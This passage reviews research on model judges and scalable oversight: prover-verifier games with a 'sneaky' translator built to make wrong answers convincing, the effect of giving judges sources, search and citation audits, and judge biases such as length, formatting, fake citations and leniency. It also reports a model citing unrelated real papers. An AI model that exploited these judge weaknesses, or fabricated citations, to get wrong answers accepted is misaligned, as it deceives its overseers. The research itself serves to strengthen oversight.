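Training an answerer to be easy to check made it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful answerer got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the one trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to make the solution easy to check. Kim and Lee built such a system by first training a solver for accuracy, then leaving it unchanged while they trained a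 "translator" to rewrite its solutions. A sneaky version of the translator tried to make wrong answers convincing.

The solver was right on 57.0% of the test problems, and 56.9% of the translated answers were correct, compared with only 22.3% in Kim and Lee's reproduction of the ordinary game. Separating solving from translating removed nearly all the loss in accuracy, but this was almost guaranteed, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's answer and an instruction to end with it. The low score for the ordinary game may also have other causes. Kim and Lee changed several details and used small, old models, and they acknowledge that their answerer could not reason before writing its solution.

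The researchers did not test legibility with people, and one of their examples gives some reason for doubt. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculates 126 for the second day and adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator also calculates 126 but then gives 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator follows the same steps but answers 126. The two solutions contain practically the same reasoning. In this one example, then, training removed the step a judge most needs, and the judge has to supply it to tell which answer is correct.

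A translator also has to keep the solver's answer when it is wrong. Kim and Lee point out in their proof that the faithful and sneaky translators are then both trying to get a wrong answer past the judge. The outcome depends entirely on the judge's ability to resist them, which Kim and Lee's accuracy figures don't measure.

An extra reward during ordinary training may be a simpler way to get clearer reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. They then removed the answer from the model's reasoning and had GPT-4o mini infer it from the rest, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

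The share of sufficient reasoning fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. It rose when Yu and colleagues added sufficiency to the reward, with little or no loss of accuracy. It still rose under a stricter measure that removed any restatement of the question, so the model hadn't simply learned to copy the question into its reasoning. But sufficient reasoning doesn't necessarily expose errors, since reasoning that leads clearly to a wrong answer can also pass the test.

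Clear reasoning seems to help a weak judge in some subjects but not others. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) cut off correct reasoning from 12 open models at many points, had much smaller models continue it, and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B solved problems the most accurately of the 12, but its reasoning ranked second to last in usefulness to the small models.

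Roytburg and colleagues then used Phi-3 Mini, one of the small models, as a judge. On competition maths, the more useful an answerer's reasoning had been, the more often Phi-3 Mini was right when it rejected a solution. The correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers inserted and 0.87 for natural ones, although each figure is based on about a dozen answerers. On graduate-level science questions, they found no such benefit after allowing for the length of the reasoning. A small model can recheck a line of algebra from the text alone, but it can't verify an unfamiliar scientific claim that way.

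## Giving the judge evidence from outside the answer

A judge that can't check an unfamiliar scientific claim from the answer alone needs outside information. Oracle-rephrase supplied some by having a stronger model check each claim, but a developer can also give the judge a source document, search results, a reference answer or a program's output. Such evidence has sometimes raised judges' accuracy far more than highlights have, but in other cases it had no effect or made the judge worse.

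Evidence seems to improve a verdict when it is true, relevant to the claim and new to the judge, and when it affects the verdict. An answerer's highlights usually give the judge no new information, because they point to facts in a question the judge has already read.

### Source documents

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave judges the same texts with and without the material those texts were meant to follow. One of their datasets, LLM-AggreFact, contains claims that people labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. They used 1,100 of these claims, half of them supported, and their main judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

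Giving Gemini the document raised its acceptance of supported claims from 57% to 85% and lowered its acceptance of unsupported ones from 42% to 26%. Balanced accuracy rose from 57.5% to 79.5% and d′ from about 0.4 to 1.7, with only a small shift towards leniency. By comparison, highlights barely changed the average d′ in the HoT experiment.

Using a stronger judge didn't make up for the missing document. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its balanced accuracy without the document was only 58.7%, while the worst of the three judges that had the document reached 77.5%. This isn't very surprising, since the labels record whether a particular document supports the claim, and a judge without that document can only go by how plausible the claim sounds.

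An example from another dataset shows how a judge can miss an error when it can't see the source. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the answerer replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. Gemini judged this cautious reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. When it could read them, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

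Seeing the source helped much less when the error was visible in the text itself. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 kinds of error by where the evidence for them lay. The source raised the share of errors found by 21 points on average when the evidence was entirely outside the text, and lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely inside. The drop came largely from translations out of English. In summaries of long documents, the judge had the evidence but apparently couldn't use it, since balanced accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 70.0%, which could be chance.

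A missing source can do more damage when a model acts on the judge's complaints. On IFEval, a set of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, answers initially met 84% of the requirements. That share fell to 70% after the answerers revised using complaints from a judge that saw only the answers. When the judge could also see the instructions, revision raised the share from 84% to 88%, but telling the answerers to revise without giving them any complaints raised it to 87%.

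Having the right material doesn't guarantee good verdicts either. On GSM8K, a school maths dataset, Gemini saw both the problem and the solution, but only about 20% of its complaints were justified, and revisions based on them lowered the share of correct solutions from 88% to 86%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same material, and revisions based on its complaints raised the share by 5.7 points.

### Searching the web

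Often nobody has supplied the right document, so the judge has to find one. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, took 2,000 questions from each of four factual datasets, entered each one into a web search engine, and gave the judge the titles and short extracts of the top three results. Accuracy rose by 3 to 44 points in all 32 combinations of the four datasets, four small judges and two answerers.

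The largest gain came when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. Its accuracy as a judge rose from 44% to 88%. When Qwen judged answers by the much larger Llama 3.1 70B on the same dataset, its accuracy rose from 61% to 77%.

Some of the corrected verdicts show how search helps. Qwen3-14B accepted the claim that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called it "a well-documented fact". The first search result named Johnny Depp, and the judge changed its verdict. In a case like this, the search result practically gives the correct answer, and the judge only has to compare two names.

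Part of the gain in accuracy may also come from a change in how lenient the judge is. Badshah and colleagues report overall accuracy, without separate rates for correct and wrong answers. If Qwen3-8B got most of the PopQA questions wrong, a judge could have become much more accurate just by rejecting more answers.

One of Badshah and colleagues' controls makes this a serious possibility. In the full system, the judge first gives a verdict from its own knowledge. If it is too uncertain, it searches and tries again, and if still too uncertain, it gives no verdict. Badshah and colleagues used half of the questions to set the two uncertainty thresholds to keep the judge's error rate below a chosen limit. They then measured coverage, the share of the remaining answers on which the judge gave a verdict.

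The table shows Qwen3-8B's coverage of its own answers with an error limit of 20%. In the third row, the judge received the prompt for judging with search results, but the space for the results was empty.

| Second attempt when uncertain | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 5% |
| Judge reconsiders its first verdict | 60% | 7% |
| Search prompt with no results | 83% | 57% |
| Search prompt with results | 100% | 74% |

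On HotpotQA, the empty prompt accounts for about three-quarters of the gain in coverage. Badshah and colleagues write that the controls without search reached at most 7%, but their table contradicts this. With a stricter error limit of 10%, the empty prompt had higher coverage than real search (9% against 4%). A judge that expects search results and sees none may become more sceptical, which would help if most of the answers were wrong. The search results still helped in most conditions, but it is unclear how much of the 44-point gain on PopQA came from them.

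Giving the judge more search results didn't help. When Qwen3-8B judged Llama 3.1 70B's answers, going from three results to nine reduced coverage from 48% to 36% on PopQA and barely changed it on the other datasets. Search also made Qwen3-8B less certain about 14% to 29% of its own answers, depending on the dataset. Badshah and colleagues describe failures in which the results were off topic or lacked the necessary fact, and others in which the judge rejected a correct answer because the results didn't contain its exact wording.

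### Wrong, diluted and partial sources

A judge given an irrelevant source can report more nonexistent errors than a judge given no source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers in which people have marked the errors. They gave Gemini the source for a different question and counted the errors it reported in answers that had none. It reported 12.4 errors per answer with no source, 20.9 with the wrong source and 7.5 with the right one. The judge seems to have treated statements as errors when the wrong source didn't mention them.

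With the wrong source, Gemini also found more of the real errors (76%, up from 61%), probably because it complained about so much of the text. These percentages are less reliable than the counts of false complaints, because a small model judged whether each complaint matched a marked error. In a larger comparison using that method, the share of errors found rose from 65% without the source to 91% with the right one. Under a stricter method based on quoted text, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it.

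Adding irrelevant documents to the right source did less harm. With ten of them, Gemini found 87% of the errors, compared with 92% when it saw only the right source.

False evidence could be worse for a judge than irrelevant evidence, but the closest test here had models answer questions rather than judge answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 44.6% correctly from its own knowledge, but only 32.8% when Kumar and colleagues presented a plausible wrong answer as fact. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.6% to 35.8% under the same conditions. A judge that relies on a false source could lose accuracy as Claude did.

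Kumar and colleagues also conclude, from a test on 166 answers, that a judge gets almost all the benefit of the right source from about a tenth of it. The three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the source text. Given only those sentences, Gemini found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when given the full source, and made slightly more false complaints.

The reverse test, which removed the most relevant sentences and kept the rest of the source, complicates this conclusion. Gemini still found 87.0% of the errors, but its false complaints nearly tripled. The removed sentences therefore helped Gemini less in finding errors than in recognizing correct statements.

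Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences in the source and required the judge to cite one for every complaint. This resembles HoT, except that the judge makes the links itself. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single run with only 33 error-free answers, where false complaints fell from about 111 to 95. But the method takes little extra work and makes the judge look for a specific conflict before complaining.

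In two cases, a more elaborate format backfired. In one, a small model worked out which source sentences supported or contradicted each claim, and Gemini received this map as text. Gemini found 97.9% of the errors but made 5.5 times as many false complaints as it did with the plain source. In the other, Gemini restated a long document before judging a summary of it, and its balanced accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%.

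### Reference answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges did very well when given a reference answer, which is an answer already known to be correct, but their questions had definite answers. Kumar and colleagues compared a task that had one correct answer with a task that had many acceptable ones.

For the first, they used 500 pairs of correct and false answers to factual questions. Gemini's balanced accuracy was 64.5% with the question alone, 85.2% with a passage containing the relevant facts and 91.9% with the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage over the passage is automatic, since a correct answer repeats the reference and the judge can accept it by matching words. The difference was smaller on false answers, of which Gemini rejected 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the passage.

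Gemini also reached 79.0% when it saw only the answer, without the question. A judge shouldn't be able to do this from the content alone, so the false answers in this dataset may differ visibly from the correct ones, such as in length or style. That makes the dataset a doubtful guide to how much giving the judge evidence would help elsewhere.

The second task was to find errors in news summaries. The reference was a summary written by a person, and the judge assessed 632 sentences. The rates in the table come from the reported accuracy and error figures.

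| Shown with the summary | Correct sentences accepted | Wrong sentences accepted | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 7% | 56.5% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Reference summary | 15% | 5% | 55.2% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Article | 70% | 16% | 76.9% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Article and reference summary | 31% | 7% | 61.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The reference summary didn't help on its own, and adding it to the article removed most of the benefit of providing the article. Two accurate summaries of the same article can mention different facts. Gemini apparently treated a sentence as wrong when the reference didn't mention what it said, even if the article did. It became stricter but also worse at telling correct sentences from wrong ones, so a more lenient threshold wouldn't have fixed the problem.

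Kumar and colleagues suggest that a judge relies on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they didn't test that explanation. Two more runs gave the same result, though all the runs used the same judge and the same set of summaries.

A judge may likewise rely too much on HoT's tagged facts if it finds them easier to use than the full question.

### Audits of citations

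Citations show where evidence might be, but a judge can't verify them without looking them up. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, tested this with 36 scenarios about rare diseases that doctors can easily confuse. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote three answers for each scenario: one from its own knowledge, one from the text of guidelines and research abstracts, and one from HEG-TKG, a database that links each fact to a paper in the medical index PubMed. Three older model judges then rated how verifiable each answer was, from 1 to 5.

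In the second round, the judges also received an audit showing which cited papers existed, what their titles were and whether they were relevant to the diseases.

| Basis of the answer | Rating without audit | Rating with audit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's own knowledge | 4.34 | 1.38 |
| Guidelines and abstracts | 4.58 | 1.43 |
| HEG-TKG | 4.59 | 4.65 |

Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), rose from −0.09 to 0.89. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that judges can't detect fabricated citations without an audit. But the first two kinds of answer contained almost no PubMed identifiers, real or fabricated. The judges mostly failed to notice that identifiers were missing, which they could have seen from the answers alone. This looks more like the trouble with omissions that Fox and colleagues found, combined with a tendency to rate how well sourced an answer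 sounds.

The audit may also have clarified for the judges what "verifiable" meant. Without it, they had to interpret the word themselves, and the near-zero agreement suggests they interpreted it differently. A useful control would have defined a verifiable answer as one with working PubMed identifiers and left out the audit.

Three neurologists also preferred the HEG-TKG answers, but by 0.67 to 1.65 points, while the judges with the audit preferred them by 3.27. On the 72 answers for which Ahmed and colleagues report both rounds, the judges' verifiability ratings correlated with the neurologists' at 0.30 without the audit and 0.25 with it. On a different set of about 47 answers, the correlation was 0.73 when the judges had the audit. The audit clearly made the judges agree with each other, but the evidence that it brought them closer to the neurologists is much weaker.

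A citation can also point to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. When Ahmed and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to cite a paper for every claim, 79% of its identifiers belonged to real papers in unrelated fields. HEG-TKG avoided this problem, but when GPT-4.1 compared 200 of its claims with the cited abstracts, it rated only 53% as following directly from them. Almost all the rest were on topic but went beyond what the abstract stated. An audit that checks only whether papers exist and are relevant would pass most of these claims.

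### Quotations verified by a program

A quotation is easier to check than a citation, because a simple program can search for the exact words in the source. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used this method in debates where two models argued for different answers to a question about a text. The judge hadn't read the text, so the debaters supported their arguments with quotations. A program put one tag around quotations that matched the text exactly and another around those that didn't.

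At first, the judge gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones, despite the tags. Khan and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to explain the tags and how to use them in its reasoning. They tested the change by turning one debater's quotations into unverified ones. With the new prompt, accuracy was high when the debater defending the wrong answer lost its verified quotations and low when the other debater did. With the earlier prompt, accuracy was about the same in both cases.

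Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, adapted the same prompt. It tells the judge not to trust unverified quotations, including text that a debater has merely put in quotation marks.

This is good evidence that a judge may need an explanation of markup before it uses it. An explanation might also have made HoT's tags more influential, but it wouldn't necessarily have made the verdicts more accurate, because an answerer can put a HoT tag around anything. The tags in the debates, by contrast, recorded the result of a check that the debaters couldn't fake.

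A developer could add a similar check to HoT by comparing the answerer's tagged copy of the question with the original. The check would have caught the miscopied number in the passage about Korean immigrants. It would have missed the football error, because the field goals the answerer did mention were real.

Verifying a quotation shows only that the words appear in the source, so the judge still has to decide whether they support the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which covers medical claims backed by exact quotations from clinical guidelines, gives the judge rules for deciding this. The judge must treat the quotation as the only evidence and ignore its own knowledge. It may use the question to understand which patients the claim is about, but not as support for the claim. If it can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one that gives the claim less credit.

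The rules also separate claims that overstate the quotation from claims that add to it, both of which an exact-match check would pass. Suppose a guideline advises doctors to consider a drug for adults with severe symptoms. A claim that doctors should give the drug to all adults overstates the advice, while a claim that also specifies a dose adds to it.

### From evidence to verdict

Even reliable evidence can be of little use to a judge if it rarely adds anything new. *ProofPatch* drew its evidence about formal mathematical statements from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It searched for counterexamples to each statement and tested whether the statement's assumptions contradicted each other. These two tests flagged only 47 of 1,527 statements as different in meaning from the original text, and 45 of those were also labeled as different. The other two seem to be labeling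 errors, since both statements are false when *n* = 0.

The judge had already rejected 40 of the 47, so this evidence could correct at most seven verdicts. Most of the unfaithful statements were true and consistent but about the wrong thing. Lean can't detect that error because it doesn't compare the statements with the original text.

How the evidence was used also seems to have mattered slightly. Adding it to the judge's prompt lowered accuracy by about seven verdicts. A fixed rule that rejected every statement that failed either test changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better. These differences are too small to show that the rule is better, but a rule at least guarantees that a decisive counterexample affects the verdict.

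In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) also limited what a judge could do without evidence. Their judge, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, chose among several answers to the same question. On HotpotQA, the system normally returned the most common answer. The judge's choice could replace it only if that choice appeared word for word in the source documents and the most common answer did not. If neither appeared, the system could return a new answer written by a model, but only if that answer appeared in the documents.

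This rule got 52 of 300 questions right, compared with 47 for the judge alone and 46 for the most common answer. It corrected five of the judge's errors and introduced no new ones, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). On a separate set of 30 questions, the rule got eight right, the judge alone three and the most common answer six.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to limiting the judge's authority, but it may also have come from new answers that none of the candidates had given. Only the system with the rule could return such answers. On the 30 questions, it returned the judge's choice four times and a new answer four times. Testing the rule without new answers would show how much the limit on the judge contributed.

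On GSM8K, the system reached 58.2% and the judge alone 56.8%. A model solved each problem itself with a consistency check, and the system returned that answer if it was in a usable form and the most common answer otherwise. The system used neither quotations nor the judge's preference, so this result compares judging answers with solving the problem again. The difference of seven questions out of 500 could easily be chance (p = 0.14).

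The quotation rule is also a crude test of whether a source supports an answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chain of reasoning that correctly names Qatar as the host of the 2022 World Cup but then gives its capital as Dubai. If a document about the region mentions Dubai for any reason, the wrong answer passes. HotpotQA deliberately includes distracting passages, which makes this more likely. The rule can also reject a correct answer worded differently from the source.

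## Known biases of model judges

Even a judge with good evidence can base its verdict partly on features unrelated to whether the answer is correct, such as its length or layout. Researchers call a consistent tendency to do this a bias. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed that model judges of chatbot answers favoured answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own answers. In 2024, Guiming Chen and colleagues showed in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* that fake references and rich formatting swayed both models and people. Some of these biases look quite different in current judges.

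To isolate a bias, researchers change one feature of an answer or prompt and count how often the verdict changes. But judges also change some verdicts when given the same prompt twice. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. If a fake citation changes ten verdicts in 100 and repetition changes four, the bias is six in 100. They tested two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

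In this work, as in most research on bias, the judges' task was always to pick the better of two answers. The same bias can take a different form, or disappear, when a judge verifies a single answer.

| Bias | Comparing two answers | Verifying one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Favours the first or second answer | Can't arise between answers, but the order of the possible verdicts may matter |
| Length | Favours the longer or shorter answer | Accepts or rejects long answers too readily |
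| Own or similar text | Favours its own answer | Accepts its own errors more readily than similar errors by another model |
| Citations and authority | Favours or avoids the answer with citations | Accepts or rejects an answer because it has citations |
| Formatting | Favours the formatted answer | Accepts formatted answers too readily |
| Readiness to accept | Can't arise if the judge has to choose one answer | Accepts too many wrong answers |

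Much of the right-hand column is inference, since there are few measurements of single verdicts. The effects could well be smaller for single verdicts, because a feature that decides between two similar answers may be too weak to make a judge accept a clearly wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. In most tests, the irrelevant changes flipped 30% of the verdicts these models had given a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. Emotional language and fake citations, however, flipped confident verdicts too.

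### Order of presentation

The simplest test for order bias is to swap the order of the two answers. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiment, swapping changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance for the two older judges, but at most six more for the 2026 judges.

The order of the answers still affects some judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When ties weren't allowed, GPT-OSS-120b reversed its preference on 24% of the pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 53%. These figures include random changes, and both models date from 2025. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that more accurate judges reversed their preferences less often on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. The correlation between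 accuracy and reversals was −0.96, but it came from only eight judges.

The direction of position bias can depend on the task. GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). When it judged summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), it favoured the second in 273 of the 329 cases where order affected its verdict. Average preferences are also misleading because opposite biases can cancel out. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first answer's share of wins differs from one half, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the difference was only 0.002. But a judge that favoured the first answer on some pairs and the second on equally many others would also score about zero.

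A common correction for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this with five judges from 2024 and 2025. Their agreement with people rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, but fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar. One answer is always better on LLMBar, so a tie is always wrong, and the correction turned some correct verdicts into ties. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders avoids this problem. It changed the accuracy of Lukassen and colleagues' typed decision models by −0.2 to +3.8 points.

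A judge that grades a single answer must choose from a list of possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that six judges favoured scores in certain positions on the list. The remedy is to ask several times, rearranging the list so that each score appears equally often in each position. The same precaution makes sense for "correct" and "incorrect", especially since Dong and colleagues found that some models are biased towards the word "No".

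### Do judges agree with themselves?

Swapping the order of two answers also shows whether a judge is consistent, even when no one knows which answer is better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 judges this way on 650 questions. Each question had six answers, and the judges compared all 15 possible pairs in both orders, choosing either answer or a tie.

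In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so the answers were closer in quality, as they would be when a developer chooses among several attempts by one model. The judges normally explained their reasoning before giving a verdict, but Feng and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that allowed only the verdict. For six of the judges, the table shows the share of pairs on which each contradicted itself.

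| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with explanation | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

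Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on nearly a quarter of the hard pairs, and GPT-5-Chat did so on almost 44%. In their summary, Feng and colleagues incorrectly give the lower figure for both Gemini and GPT-5.

When told not to write an explanation, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set, but only seven did on the hard set. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need to reason first, while some of the best models do as well or better without it. Not every model fits this pattern. On the hard set, GPT-4o mini became more consistent without an explanation, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, became slightly less so. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have reasoned internally in both conditions, since the prompt ruled out only a written explanation.

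A further measure, meant to detect circular preferences among three or more answers, counts how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to fit a single ranking. The average was 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat on the hard set. But each pair with conflicting verdicts requires at least one change, which accounts for about 3.8 (0.250 × 15) and 6.5 (0.436 × 15) of these changes, respectively. Circular preferences therefore added very little to the effect of order and chance.

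When the judge wrote its criteria once per question and applied them to every pair, contradictions fell by 16.1% in relative terms. A panel of three strong judges barely improved on its best member (24.5% against 25.0% on the hard set). Debate between copies of one model increased contradictions in three of four tests. In the fourth, it reduced Qwen3-30B's contradiction rate from 64.9% to 51.8%, but the 64.9% was measured when the model gave only a verdict. When the same model explained itself before giving a verdict, its rate was 41.3% without debate.

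Twenty graduate students disagreed on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones, which Feng and colleagues take as evidence that human judgment is unreliable. But different students judged the two orders, so these figures measure disagreement between people rather than one person's inconsistency.

More consistent judges tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.89 between inconsistency and error rates on two benchmarks. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never contradict itself, and neither would a verifier that accepted everything.

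### Length and formatting

To isolate the effect of length, Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. To isolate the effect of formatting, Soumik paired plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The table shows the share of pairs on which each judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share on which it preferred the shorter or plain one.

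| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers is based on a difference of six pairs and could be chance. All five judges usually recognised when extra length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases.

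Newer judges seem to rate padded answers lower. All five judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues (2026) showed a bias when the better answer was padded, despite a prompt instruction to ignore length. Earlier tests had padded only the worse answer, so a judge that rates padded answers lower would have looked unbiased or even more accurate. Whether this tendency is a fault is debatable, since padding can make an answer less clear.

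Markdown may also make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for every model judge except GPT-4o. The sample is very small, and other evidence suggests people like formatting too. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes on a French website where people compare chatbots. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, after allowing for the model and other formatting, though the bold text may not have caused the difference.

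Formatting bias is easier to correct than length bias, because a developer can convert every answer to plain text before judging. Requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict also reduced the preference for Markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Soumik found no method that consistently reduced length bias. Cutting answers to equal length could remove important content.

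### The judge's own and similar text

A judge may score its own answers highly because they are better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher on average than other models' answers, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. However, labels naming an answer's author biased the scores in both directions, so hiding the author's name is a sensible precaution.

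*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) describes a control for measuring self-preference that would also suit verification. It takes questions that the judge answered wrongly and compares how often the judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. The judge probably finds these questions hard to judge whoever wrote the answer, and without the control this difficulty would look like self-preference.

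The judge may also favour text that merely resembles its own. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer low-perplexity text, which they find easy to predict. For this reason, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) records how probable the judge finds each answer and tests how much of the judge's preference for its own model family this explains. If familiarity is the cause, hiding names won't remove the bias. A judge from another family might help, although different models make some of the same mistakes.

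### Citations and authority

Lukassen and colleagues added invented book references, web links and quotations to answers. Adding them to the better answer flipped verdicts by the 2026 judges, which suggests that the judges counted them against it. Earlier studies instead described judges deferring to such additions.

It may also be good judgment, since the citations were fake and some were implausible. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) uses a better design, combining true and false claims with real and fake citations to distinguish a judge that distrusts all citations from one that recognises fake ones.

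*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses prompts that add fake studies and academic jargon to wrong answers and rewrite correct answers in a casual, hesitant and unformatted style. This approach is less informative because a judge that chooses the wrong answer may be responding to any of these changes.

None of Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 judges showed a bias towards answers said to be preferred by most people or written by a famous model. Emotional language swayed them at least as much as it had swayed the older judges. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole effect.

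The most promising way to correct for bias from citations is to check them and give the judge the results. Telling the judge to ignore citations would also make it ignore real evidence.

### Readiness to accept

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls excessive leniency "agreeableness bias". *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which judges rejected fewer than 25% of wrong outputs. Tu and colleagues found that showing weaker judges the reasoning behind an answer can make them more lenient.

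A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that a judge is lenient, because most of the answers may be correct. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) makes it possible to examine a judge's acceptance rate separately from its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In the study, language models explained why a request was denied under a set of rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify them. The explanation mentioned only the assets. It was true, but if the family had reduced their assets and reapplied, they would have been rejected because of the home.

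Arunkumar counts an explanation as valid if changing the facts it cites could get the request approved. A program can check this using the rules. Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on questions including whether the stated reasons were correct and whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved.

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC, correct reasons | AUROC, would the change work? |
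|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen valid explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It doesn't depend on which rating a developer treats as acceptance, so general leniency affects it less than it affects an acceptance rate. If the ratings come from two bell curves of equal width,

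d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

An AUROC of 0.62 then corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4, and 0.97 to about 2.7.

The figures for correct reasons are low partly because the question was about correctness, and a correct reason can still be useless to the applicant. Even perfect ratings of correctness might therefore not predict which explanations were valid. But the ratings also barely predicted whether an explanation named a real cause of the denial, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56. This second test is a little crude, because an explanation that names one real cause and several false ones still passes.

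Asking whether the change would work made a large difference for the two better judges. GPT-6 Luna did just as well when this was the only question in the prompt. Park and colleagues saw something similar when they told a judge which kinds of error to look for. Arunkumar also found no sign of self-preference, since leaving out each judge's own explanations changed no AUROC by more than 0.005.

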